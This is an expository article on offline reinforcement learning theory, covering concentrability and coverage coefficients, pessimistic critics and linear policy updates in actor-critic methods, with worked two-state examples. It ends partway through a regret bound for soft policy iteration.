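# Concentrability and feature coverage in offline reinforcement learning with linear policy updates

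## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision earns some reward and also changes the situation in which the next one is made. An online algorithm learns by trying decisions, observing the results and adjusting. Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning produces a rule for future decisions using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results.

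The usual reason for accepting this restriction is that experimenting can hurt people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the intended uses. In these settings, accurate simulators of the patients, users or students are hard to build, so an algorithm that experiments while it still knows little would do so on real people. Learning from logs of normal operation avoids that risk. However, the logs reflect how often each situation arose under the old policy, and a new policy will change those frequencies.

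### The decision process

The standard model is the discounted Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial distribution d_0 over states, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step gives a reward R(s, a) between 0 and some maximum R_max. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

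A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the discounted total reward that it earns on average:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_t ]

The Q-function is the same total for a trajectory that begins with a particular state and action and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

Averaging Q^π(s, a) over the policy's own actions gives the value of the state, V^π(s). The advantage is the difference between the two:

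A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

If the advantage is positive, taking a once in s and then following π gives a higher expected return than following π throughout. In any state, the advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from π.

Methods that estimate Q^π mostly rely on a recursion. For any function f of state and action, write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. The Bellman operator T^π turns f into a new function:

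(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′∼P(·|s,a)}[ f(s′, π) ]

T^π adds the immediate reward to the discounted value that f assigns to the next state. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. Repeatedly applying T^π to any other function leads to Q^π, and each application multiplies the largest difference from Q^π by at most γ. The difference f − T^π f, called the Bellman error, is nonzero at the states and actions where f is inconsistent with itself.

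A two-state process from *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) illustrates the definitions. The discount factor is 1/2 and every trajectory starts in s_1. From either state, action 0 leads to s_1 and action 1 leads to s_2. In s_1 the rewards are 1/4 for action 0 and 5/4 for action 1; in s_2 they are 3/4 and 7/4. Let π choose action 1 with probability 3/4 in s_1 and 1/4 in s_2. Its expected reward is 1 in both states, so both states have value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and J(π) = 2. Action 1 has an advantage of 1/4 in s_1 and 3/4 in s_2, which suggests that π should choose it more often.

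### Occupancy and the data

The occupancy d^π is the discounted frequency with which π visits each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr_π[ s_t = s, a_t = a ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one, so d^π is a probability distribution, and the return is an average over it: J(π) = E_{d^π}[R] / (1 − γ). Summing over actions gives the state occupancy d^π(s), which obeys a balance equation. A state receives its weight either from the start of a trajectory or from the pairs that lead into it:

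d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose someone collected data in the two-state process by flipping a fair coin to choose each action. The table compares the resulting frequencies with those of π and of a policy that always takes action 1.

| State and action | Coin-flip data | Policy π | Always action 1 | Advantage under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1, action 0 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0 | −0.75 |
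| s_1, action 1 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| s_2, action 0 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.25 |
| s_2, action 1 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A quarter of the data comes from s_2, while the policy that always takes action 1 spends half its discounted time there. Part of this mismatch comes from the choice of action within a state, which the learner can easily work out because it knows its own policy. The rest comes from the transitions. Li and colleagues compare the process with a twin in which the next state is a fair coin flip whatever the action. If the data are collected by choosing actions with a fair coin, the state-action frequencies are the same in both processes, yet π spends 30% of its discounted time in s_2 in the original and 25% in the twin. The frequencies in the data therefore do not determine how often another policy visits each state. Estimating every transition separately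 is infeasible when there are very many states.

The dataset consists of tuples (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The pair (s, a) is drawn from the behaviour data distribution d^D, and the process generates the reward and next state. Theory usually treats the tuples as independent, although real logs come as trajectories, in which one tuple leads to the next. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that independent sampling can also produce any state, whether or not a preceding step could reach it. So d^D need not be the occupancy of any policy.

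### Actor, critic and comparator

Many offline methods work in rounds, using a critic and an actor. In round k, the critic f_k estimates the Q-function of the current policy π_k. The actor is the policy, which the method then shifts towards actions with a high estimated advantage, A_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) − f_k(s, π_k). Fitting the critic requires full tuples from the data, but updating the actor requires only state-action pairs because the advantage is computed from the critic.

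The method picks its critic from a class F of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of some features, and its guarantees depend on conditions on F. Realizability means that F contains the true value function Q^π. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman operator T^π to any function in F gives a function in F. Adding functions to F cannot break realizability, but it can break completeness, as Chen and Jiang (2019) note in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, because the operator may map a new function outside the enlarged class.

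An offline method cannot be expected to find the best possible policy if the dataset contains no information about what that policy does. Offline guarantees instead compare the learned policy π̂ with a comparator policy π_cp, which need not be optimal, and bound the shortfall J(π_cp) − J(π̂). The bound shrinks as the dataset grows and worsens as the data cover the comparator less well. In the simplest case, it grows with the largest ratio of d^π_cp to d^D (density coverage). Because π_cp can be any policy, the guarantee means that the learned policy is about as good as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee can still be useful when the data miss the optimal policy, provided that they cover another good one.

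It may seem odd that only the comparator needs coverage, and not the policy that the method ends up with. Jiang and Xie explain this with a problem that has a single state and several actions, each with an unknown mean reward R(a). Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward is risky, because an action with few samples may look good by luck. Suppose the learner computes a lower confidence bound R⁻(a) for each action instead and picks the action â with the highest bound. For any comparator action a_cp,

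R(a_cp) − R(â) ≤ R(a_cp) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a_cp) − R⁻(a_cp)

The first step holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the second holds because â has the highest lower bound. Only the uncertainty about a_cp remains on the right-hand side. A lucky estimate for a poorly sampled action cannot cause harm, since the action's lower bound stays low.

A pessimistic critic extends this idea to many states. A critic f implies a return J_f(π), the average of f(s, π) over initial states. The critic is pessimistic if J_f(π) exceeds J(π) by at most a small tolerance.

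### Log-linear policies and the linear update

A policy with its own parameters has a vector θ that fixes the action probabilities in every state at once. The simplest useful case is the log-linear policy. It starts from a feature vector φ(s, a) for each state-action pair and sets

π_θ(a | s) = exp(θᵀφ(s, a)) / Z(s, θ), where Z(s, θ) = Σ_{a′} exp(θᵀφ(s, a′))

The score is the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) with respect to θ, the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more likely in state s. Taking logarithms gives log π_θ(a | s) = θᵀφ(s, a) − log Z(s, θ). The gradient of the first term is φ(s, a). The gradient of log Z is Σ_{a′} exp(θᵀφ(s, a′)) φ(s, a′) / Z(s, θ), and this is just the average feature over the policy's own actions. Hence

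∇ log π_θ(a | s) = φ(s, a) − E_{a′∼π_θ(·|s)}[ φ(s, a′) ]

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call this the centred version of the feature. They also give the counterpart for neural networks, which replaces φ with the gradient of the network's output.

Centring has an immediate consequence: in every state, the score averages to zero under the policy itself. The same holds for any differentiable policy, because

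Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The score of π generally does not average to zero over actions drawn from a different policy. In the two-state process, let π be log-linear with a single parameter θ = log 3 and features φ(s_1, a) = a and φ(s_2, a) = −a. In s_1, π chooses action 1 with probability 3/4 and action 0 with probability 1/4, and the score is 1/4 for action 1 and −3/4 for action 0. The average score in s_1 is therefore zero under π, but −1/4 under the coin-flip data, which weight the two actions equally.

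The actor changes the policy by moving the parameters in some direction v_k with step size η:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηv_k

Adding ηv_k to the parameters of a log-linear policy multiplies each probability π_k(a | s) by exp(ηv_kᵀφ(s, a)) and then rescales within each state. To first order in η, the log-probability of an action changes by ηv_kᵀ∇ log π_k(a | s), which is linear in the score ∇ log π_k(a | s). This change should be proportional to the critic's advantage A_k(s, a), so a good direction v_k makes v_kᵀ∇ log π_k(a | s) close to A_k(s, a). The actor and the critic are compatible if some direction makes the two equal for every state and action.

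### Which average matters

An exact identity shows where errors in the critic and the actor enter the return. For any policy π, any comparator π_cp and any function f,

(1 − γ)[J(π_cp) − J(π)] = E_{d^π_cp}[f(s, π_cp) − f(s, π)] + E_{d^π_cp}[T^π f − f] + E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]

The proof uses only the balance equation. Applying it to π_cp shows that the first two terms add up to (1 − γ)[J(π_cp) − J_f(π)], and applying it to π shows that the third term equals (1 − γ)[J_f(π) − J(π)]. Adding these two expressions gives the left-hand side.

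If the critic is exact, so that f = Q^π, both Bellman errors vanish and only the comparator's average of the advantage remains. In the table's example, the policy that always takes action 1 has return 5/4 + 7/4 = 3, one more than π's. Its average of π's advantage is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and dividing by 1 − γ = 1/2 gives 1, which matches this difference. Over the coin-flip data, the same advantage averages −0.125, so someone who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to gain.

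With an estimated critic, pessimism controls the third term, which is large only when the critic overestimates the return of π, so the data need not cover the learned policy. The other two terms are averages over the comparator's occupancy. The first averages the critic's advantage, and the second averages its Bellman error, T^π f − f. Li and colleagues show that, over many rounds of linear updates, the average of the first term is at most a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, plus the comparator's average of A_k − v_kᵀ∇ log π_k, the part of the advantage that the update fails to match.

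Training can make either error small only on the data, typically by minimising its average square. Writing e(s, a) for the error in question, the problem is to find conditions under which

E_{(s,a)∼d^D}[ e(s, a)² ] ≈ 0  ⟹  E_{(s,a)∼d^π_cp}[ e(s, a) ] ≈ 0

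## How a bounded density ratio carries errors from the data to the target policy

The simplest condition limits how much more often the comparator visits a state-action pair than the data do. The density coverage coefficient, also known as the concentrability coefficient, is the largest such ratio:

C = max_{s,a} d^π_cp(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

The ratio is set to zero for any state-action pair that has zero probability under both distributions, and C is infinite if the comparator visits a pair that the data distribution does not. Since both distributions sum to one, C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the distributions are identical. In the two-state process with coin-flip data, the policy that always takes action 1 has a ratio of 0.5/0.375 = 4/3 in s_1 and 0.5/0.125 = 4 in s_2, so C = 4. The policy π from the same example behaves more like the coin flip and has C = 1.8.

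### The transfer lemma

Let g be any function of state and action that is never negative. Then

E_{d^π_cp}[g] ≤ C · E_{d^D}[g]

By the definition of C, d^π_cp(s, a) ≤ C · d^D(s, a) for every pair. Because g(s, a) is not negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, and summing over all pairs gives Σ d^π_cp(s, a) g(s, a) ≤ C · Σ d^D(s, a) g(s, a). The proof uses no other property of g, and the number of states does not appear in the result. No smaller factor than C works for every g, because the two sides are equal when g is 1 at the pair with the largest ratio and 0 elsewhere.

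Errors in a critic or a policy update can have either sign, so the lemma does not apply to them directly. It does apply to their squares:

|E_{d^π_cp}[e]| ≤ √(E_{d^π_cp}[e²]) ≤ √C · √(E_{d^D}[e²])

The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second follows from the transfer lemma with g = e². For example, if the root mean squared error on the data is 0.1 and the comparator has C = 4, the average error under the comparator is at most 0.2.

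Jiang and Xie use this argument to turn a regression guarantee into a guarantee about returns. They consider a critic f that minimises an estimate of the squared Bellman error over a finite, Bellman-complete class F. Let V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) be the largest possible return, and let C_π be the density coverage coefficient with π as the target. With n independent tuples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

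|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_π log(|F|/δ) / n)

where c is a fixed constant. To keep the bound at a given level, n must grow in proportion to C_π. This factor can outweigh the complexity of the model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a linear model with only five features, which would still need an enormous dataset if C were 10,000.

### Why the error has to be squared

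Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, with errors +1 and −1. The average error on the data is 0. A target policy that visits only the first point has an average error of 1, although C is only 1/(1/2) = 2. Collecting more data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact frequencies. The mean squared error on the data is 1, so the squared version correctly bounds the target policy's average error by √(2 · 1) = √2.

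The same problem occurs in the two-state process. Although C is only 4, the average advantage of π is negative over the coin-flip data but positive under the policy that always takes action 1. A training method that only brings the average error on the data to zero therefore gives no guarantee about the comparator, even when coverage is good.

Li and colleagues point out that the policy update requires controlling f_k(s, π_cp) − f_k(s, π_k), the critic's value for the comparator's actions minus its value for the current policy's actions. This difference can be positive in some states and negative in others, so a small average on the data does not imply a small average under the comparator.

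### Averaging the ratio instead of taking its maximum

The largest ratio may occur at a pair that the comparator hardly ever visits. A coefficient based on the average squared ratio is less sensitive to such pairs. Write w(s, a) = d^π_cp(s, a)/d^D(s, a) and suppose that w is finite everywhere. Multiplying by w inside an average over the data gives the comparator's average, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality yields

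|E_{d^π_cp}[e]| = |E_{d^D}[w e]| ≤ √(E_{d^D}[w²]) · √(E_{d^D}[e²])

The second-moment coefficient E_{d^D}[w²] takes the place of C. It is never larger than C, because

E_{d^D}[w²] = Σ_{s,a} d^D(s, a) w(s, a) · w(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} d^π_cp(s, a) w(s, a) ≤ C

The last step holds because an average of w cannot exceed its maximum. For the policy that always takes action 1, the second-moment coefficient is 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 4 ≈ 2.67, compared with C = 4. For π, it is about 1.27, compared with C = 1.8. The second-moment coefficient is the smallest constant that works for every error function, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when the error is proportional to w.

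The difference between C and the second-moment coefficient can be much larger with continuous actions. In a one-step problem, for example, the actions in the data might come from a normal distribution and the comparator's actions from the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation. The density ratio then grows without limit in one tail, so C is infinite, while the second-moment coefficient is e ≈ 2.72.

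The bound improves further if the error averages exactly zero on the data. Replacing w with w − 1 then leaves E_{d^D}[w e] unchanged, and the factor becomes √(E_{d^D}[w²] − 1), which is at most √(C − 1). In the example with errors +1 and −1, this bound is √(2 − 1) × 1 = 1, which equals the error under the target policy.

The second-moment coefficient bounds the critic's average error under the comparator, but not its average squared error. A method that needs the critic to be accurate on individual state-action pairs under the comparator still needs C, or another coefficient that compares squared errors under the data and comparator distributions.

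### Comparison with reweighting whole trajectories

Trajectory importance sampling estimates the return of a policy without a value function. It takes trajectories of H steps that a behaviour policy π_D produced and multiplies the return of each by the weight

Π_{t=0}^{H−1} π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t)

Each trajectory's weight is the product, over its steps, of the action's probability under π divided by its probability under π_D. Because the transition probabilities cancel, this product equals the probability of the whole trajectory under π divided by its probability under π_D, so the weighted average is correct in expectation. However, if the ratio at a single step can be as large as C_A, the weight over H steps can be as large as C_A^H. Jiang and Xie's error bound for n trajectories is proportional to √(C_A^H / n).

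A process with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state, illustrates the problem. The behaviour policy chooses uniformly, and the target policy always takes action 1. A trajectory of length H has weight 2^H if it contains only action 1, and 0 otherwise. At H = 20 the weight is 1,048,576, and only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories has roughly a 1% chance of containing such a trajectory.

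Yet the same dataset contains 200,000 steps, and about half of them record the reward for action 1. Each action has frequency 1/2 in the data and the target policy always takes action 1, so C = 2 for every H. Jiang and Xie call the exponential growth of the trajectory weights the curse of horizon. Methods based on C avoid it here because they use the Markov property. All 2^H action sequences pass through the same state, so a step from any of them is informative.

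Importance sampling does not need a value function class that satisfies realizability or completeness, and it still works when the recorded observations do not reveal the full state. It is practical for one-step problems and for target policies close to the behaviour policy. For example, if no single-step ratio exceeds 1.05, the weight over 20 steps is at most about 2.65.

### How the condition became weaker over time

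Early guarantees for approximate dynamic programming depended on the largest error over all states. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, observed that these guarantees have limited practical use, because regression minimises a weighted squared error and may leave a large error at a few states. Munos therefore derived bounds in terms of squared errors. Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, also argued that accuracy over the whole state space was neither realistic nor necessary. Squared-error bounds need a condition that connects the distribution used in the regression with the states that policies reach.

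The strictest condition, which goes back to Munos's 2003 paper, concerns single transitions. In its usual form, it requires P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C · d^D(s′) for every s, a and s′, where d^D(s′) is the frequency of state s′ in the data. If the data also cover the initial states to the same degree, the balance equation gives, for every policy,

d^π(s′) ≤ (1 − γ) C d^D(s′) + γ C d^D(s′) = C d^D(s′)

This condition is very restrictive when transitions are deterministic. Every state s′ that some action leads to must satisfy 1 ≤ C · d^D(s′), and summing over N such states gives C ≥ N. Covering the actions as well adds another factor.

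Munos (2007) and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) also used a condition on where policies can be after several steps. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the state distribution that any sequence of m policies can produce and the data distribution. Their coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

(1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m)

The weights sum to one and eventually shrink geometrically, so the ratios may grow with m as long as the weighted sum stays finite. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that the performance loss depends on the expected square of a density ratio, an early form of the second-moment coefficient.

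Chen and Jiang adopted a simpler definition. They call a distribution admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes over time, produces it at some time step. Their C is the largest ratio of any admissible distribution to the data distribution. They use it to analyse fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under the previous fit. For a complete class F, a shortfall of at most εV_max from the optimal return requires a number of tuples of order

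C · log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

All these conditions range over every policy, but Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) based their analysis in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* on a single policy. They define C^π as the largest ratio of d^π to the data distribution, and write C* for its value at an optimal policy. The definition had appeared in earlier work, but most offline guarantees still took the maximum over policies. If an optimal policy collected the data, C* = 1, even if the data contain nothing about any other policy.

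The two-state process with coin-flip data shows how much the choice matters.

| Distributions that the data must cover | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Occupancy of π | 1.8 |
| Occupancy of the policy that always takes action 1 | 4 |
| Occupancy of every policy | 4 |
| Distribution of every policy at each separate time step | 8 |

The last value is twice the one above it because a policy can be in s_2 and take action 1 with certainty at a given time step, but it can spend at most half of its discounted time doing so.

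### Pessimism and coverage of a single policy

The exact identity for the difference in returns includes the critic's average Bellman error under the learned policy. Without pessimism, bounding this error by the error on the data requires the data to cover the learned policy. That policy depends on the random sample, so the earlier analyses had to assume coverage of every policy the algorithm might return.

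Rashidinejad and colleagues show that choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail when this requirement is not met, so the requirement is not just a weakness of the proofs. In their example, which has one state, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. A single lucky sample can then give an inferior action the highest average. They prove that, for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem of this general type in which choosing the highest average has an expected loss of almost 0.3, even though more than 90% of the samples come from the best action. C* is then at most 1.1, but the coefficients of the rarely sampled actions are very large. Choosing the highest lower confidence bound instead gives a loss of order √(C* log N / N), where N is the number of samples and the number of actions is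 fixed.

Extending this to many steps is difficult because C_π then depends on unknown transitions. The obvious lower bound on a policy's return is the critic's estimate minus the error bound from the transfer lemma, and that error bound contains C_π. In a one-step problem, C_π can be computed from the action probabilities of the policy that collected the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses a pessimistic method for such problems that subtracts a penalty proportional to √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient of policy π. The method's loss is at most proportional to √(C* − 1), but it requires C(π) for every candidate policy.

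Jiang and Xie describe a way around this that does not use C_π at all. For each policy π, keep every function in F whose estimated squared Bellman error on the data is below a threshold ε_0. The threshold is set high enough that, with high probability, the true value function Q^π is among them. Let J⁻(π) be the lowest return that any of the remaining functions implies, and choose the policy π̂ with the highest J⁻. Then

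J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_cp) − J⁻(π_cp) ≤ √(2C ε_0) / (1 − γ)

The first inequality follows as it did for a single state. The second applies the transfer lemma to the function that attains J⁻(π_cp), and is the only step that uses coverage. If the data cover another policy poorly, functions with very different implied returns may remain candidates for its value function. This lowers its J⁻ and makes the algorithm less likely to choose it, but the guarantee still holds. F must contain the value functions of these other policies, but it needs to be Bellman-complete only for the comparator.

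Single-policy coverage also connects offline reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which copies an expert's actions. For one-step problems with S ≥ 2 states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism achieves a loss of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. If C* = 1, the first term disappears and the loss falls as 1/N, as in imitation learning. For larger C* it falls as 1/√N. The algorithm does not need to know which case applies. For problems with many steps, their upper bound is larger than their lower bound by powers of 1/(1 − γ).

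### The best coverage that any dataset could provide

Sometimes no dataset can cover every policy well. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverability coefficient as the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the process. This coefficient depends only on the process and the set of policies.

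They show that coverability can be calculated without searching over data distributions. For each state-action pair, take the highest frequency with which any policy visits it, and add these frequencies up:

C_cov = Σ_{s,a} max_π d^π(s, a)

C_cov is the sum of max_π d^π(s, a) over all state-action pairs. If a data distribution μ has coefficient C, then max_π d^π(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every pair, and summing both sides gives C_cov ≤ C. Data whose frequencies are proportional to max_π d^π(s, a) achieve C_cov exactly. The finite-horizon version computes this sum separately for each time step and takes the largest, but the same argument applies to discounted occupancies.

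In the two-state process, the highest frequencies in s_1 are 1 for action 0 and 2/3 for action 1, and in s_2 they are 1/3 for action 0 and 1/2 for action 1. These sum to 2.5, so the best possible data would have an all-policy coefficient of 2.5, compared with 4 for the coin-flip data. It would contain fewer examples of action 1 in s_1 than the coin-flip data and more of action 1 in s_2.

No frequency can exceed 1, so C_cov is at most the number of state-action pairs. It is often much smaller, because policies that visit the same pairs share the same data. In a video game, for example, the state may be an image while a small number of hidden states determine what happens next. If each image reveals its hidden state, C_cov is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many images there are. Xie and colleagues show that adding background noise that the actions do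 not affect leaves this bound unchanged.

A tree is the opposite case, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state and paths never meet again. With |A| actions and depth H, for each of the |A|^H final positions, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the coefficient for that time step is |A|^H. With two actions and H = 20, it exceeds one million. Chen and Jiang use such a tree to show that the process causes the problem, not a poor choice of data. Every final position gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that gives it slightly more often. Finding that position takes a number of samples exponential in H, even if the learner can choose what data to collect. Trajectory importance sampling also needs exponentially many samples, so C is an improvement only where different trajectories pass through the same states.

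Coverability also matters for online learning. Xie and colleagues prove that if C_cov is small and the function class is Bellman-complete, an existing exploration algorithm learns efficiently without knowing which data distribution would be best. Over T episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the optimal policy grows in proportion to H√(C_cov · T), apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the function class. The existence of data that cover only the optimal policy does not guarantee efficient online learning. The optimal policy's own trajectories have C* = 1 in every process, so this condition does not exclude even the hardest exploration problems.

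### Where the coefficient fails

One missing pair is enough to make C infinite. Suppose the comparator spends 0.1% of its discounted time at a pair that the data do not contain, and matches the data closely everywhere else. The bound then says nothing, although the missing pair can have only a limited effect on the return. Rashidinejad and colleagues suggest applying the ratio condition only to a subset of pairs and accounting for the rest separately. If the comparator spends a fraction ξ of its time outside the subset, the largest ratio inside it is C′, and no error exceeds e_max in size, then

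|E_{d^π_cp}[e]| ≤ √C′ · √(E_{d^D}[e²]) + ξ e_max

With ξ = 0.001, the missing pair adds at most 0.001 e_max. This bound is useful only if the comparator rarely visits the missing pairs. A deterministic comparator with continuous actions may choose exact values that a randomised behaviour policy produces with probability zero, in which case ξ can be 1.

C is so sensitive because it has to hold for every possible error function, including one that is nonzero only at the missing pair. Restricting the possible errors gives smaller coefficients, and the best-known restriction is to errors linear in known features. Another approach considers errors in a model of the transitions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares two coefficients of this type. Robust concentrability takes the worst case over a set of candidate models, and it is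 at most the density-ratio coefficient if the set contains the true model. Bayesian concentrability uses a probability distribution over the models and is never larger than the robust version.

C also cannot be read directly from the data. When there are few states, counting gives an estimate of the denominator d^D, but the numerator d^π_cp depends on where the comparator's actions lead. For example, coin-flip data have the same state-action frequencies in the two-state process and its twin, but the policy that always takes action 1 has C = 4 in the original and C = 2 in the twin. Telling the two apart requires estimating the transitions from the recorded next states, which is infeasible in large state spaces. A pessimistic algorithm does not need C as an input, but its user cannot calculate from the logs alone how strong its guarantee is.

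## Updating each state separately, and updating shared parameters

An actor-critic method has to control both the critic's error and the actor's error under the comparator, and the two do not require the same coverage. An actor that can change the policy in each state separately needs no coverage. But if one parameter vector sets the policy in every state, the actor can fail even with good coverage, unlimited data and an exact critic.

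### Separating the actor's error from the critic's

The identity for the difference in returns, which Jiang and Xie call the generalised performance-difference lemma, applies in every round, with the current policy π_k and its critic f_k. After K rounds, the method outputs a mixture π̂, which picks one of π_1, …, π_K uniformly at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. The return of π̂ is the average of the K returns, so averaging the identity over the rounds gives

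(1 − γ)[J(π_cp) − J(π̂)] = Reg_K/K + (1/K) Σ_k ( E_{d^π_cp}[T^{π_k} f_k − f_k] + E_{d^{π_k}}[f_k − T^{π_k} f_k] )

where

Reg_K/K = (1/K) Σ_k E_{s∼d^π_cp}[ f_k(s, π_cp) − f_k(s, π_k) ]

Reg_K/K is the actor-side regret. In each round, it compares the critic's values for the comparator's actions and the current policy's actions in the states the comparator visits. The other two terms are Bellman errors of the critic.

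The regret is also a difference in returns, but in a slightly different process. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) keeps the transitions and changes the reward to f_k(s, a) − γE[f_k(s′, π_k)]. With this reward, the critic f_k is the exact Q-function of π_k, and the regret in round k is 1 − γ times the difference between the comparator's return and π_k's. The new reward differs from the true one by the critic's Bellman error. The actor's update can therefore use the critic as if it were correct, because the Bellman error terms account for any mistake in it.

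### What a pessimistic critic guarantees

Li and colleagues describe the critic as an oracle, meaning a routine whose inner workings do not matter as long as its output meets certain conditions. Given any policy π, the oracle must return a function f that satisfies

J_f(π) − J(π) ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) and E_{d^π_cp}[T^π f − f] ≤ ε_b

The first condition is pessimism with a tolerance, and it keeps the average Bellman error under π's own occupancy at or below ε_r. The second condition controls the Bellman error under the comparator's occupancy. Together they give

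J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ (Reg_K/K + ε_r + ε_b)/(1 − γ)

Bellman residual minimisation is one way to build such a critic. It selects functions whose squared Bellman error on the data is small. The obvious estimate of this error averages the squared differences between f(s, a) and the observed target r + γf(s′, π). When the next state is random, this estimate is too high by the variance of the target, and that variance depends on f.

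For example, let γ = 1/2 and suppose that a state-action pair gives no reward and leads to one of two next states with equal probability. A function f assigns the values 0 and 4 to the next states and 1 to the pair. The observed target is then either 0 or 2. Its average is 1, so f has zero Bellman error at the pair, but the squared difference between f's value and the observed target is always 1. Another function h assigns 2 to both next states and 1.5 to the pair. Its target is always 1, so the squared difference is only 0.25. Minimising the average squared difference therefore selects h, although only f has zero Bellman error at the pair, and more data would not change this.

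A simulator would allow drawing two independent next states from the same state-action pair and multiplying the two differences, but a fixed dataset usually has only one next state per pair. Jiang and Xie describe a correction that Antos and colleagues proposed in 2008. It fits a second function g to the same targets and subtracts g's squared error. In the example, the best prediction of f's targets is 1, with a squared error of 1, so the corrected estimate for f is 0. The targets of h have no variance, so its estimate stays at 0.25. The best predictor of f's targets is T^π f, so the correction requires F to be Bellman-complete.

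The critic is then the function with the lowest implied return among those whose corrected estimate is below the threshold ε_0. This threshold is of order V_max²/N times the complexity of the function and policy classes, where N is the number of tuples. Because Q^π passes it with high probability, ε_r = 0. The transfer lemma gives the other tolerance:

E_{d^π_cp}[T^π f − f] ≤ √( C · E_{d^D}[(T^π f − f)²] ), which is of order √(C ε_0)

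So ε_b grows with √C, where C compares the comparator's occupancy with the critic's data, which may be separate from the actor's.

Li and colleagues also describe a critic that does not need Bellman completeness. It limits the average Bellman error under many reweightings of the data instead of the average squared error. F then has to contain only the value functions, but the method also needs a class of weights that includes the density ratio d^π_cp/d^D. The resulting ε_b is proportional to C instead of √C.

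The critic does not need full coverage of the comparator. Xie and colleagues compare the data with an intermediate distribution that the data cover well, and add a separate term for the part of the comparator's occupancy that this distribution leaves out. This term is small if the critic's Bellman error is small on that part. The intermediate distribution appears only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the best choice of distribution. Several earlier methods instead required the user to set a density threshold in advance, which is difficult without a way to test the resulting policy.

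### Pessimistic soft policy iteration

The remaining task is to keep the actor-side regret small. Pessimistic soft policy iteration, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues introduced, starts from a policy π_1 that chooses actions uniformly. In each round, it computes a pessimistic critic f_k for π_k and then updates every state by

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(ηf_k(s, a))

In practice, their critic minimises the implied return plus a penalty proportional to the estimated squared Bellman error, which replaces the fixed threshold.

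In both states of the two-state process, Q^π is exactly 1 higher for action 1 than for action 0. With an exact critic and η = log 2, one update therefore doubles the odds of action 1, from 3:1 to 6:1 in s_1 and from 1:3 to 2:3 in s_2. The new probabilities of action 1 are 6/7 in s_1 and 2/5 in s_2.

The same update solves a small optimisation problem in each state. The new action distribution maximises

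f_k(s, π) − (1/η) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s))

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. The method therefore moves towards actions with high estimated values but limits the size of each move. Updates of this form are called mirror descent.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size,

Reg_K/K ≤ V_max √( KL(π_cp ‖ π_1) / (2K) )

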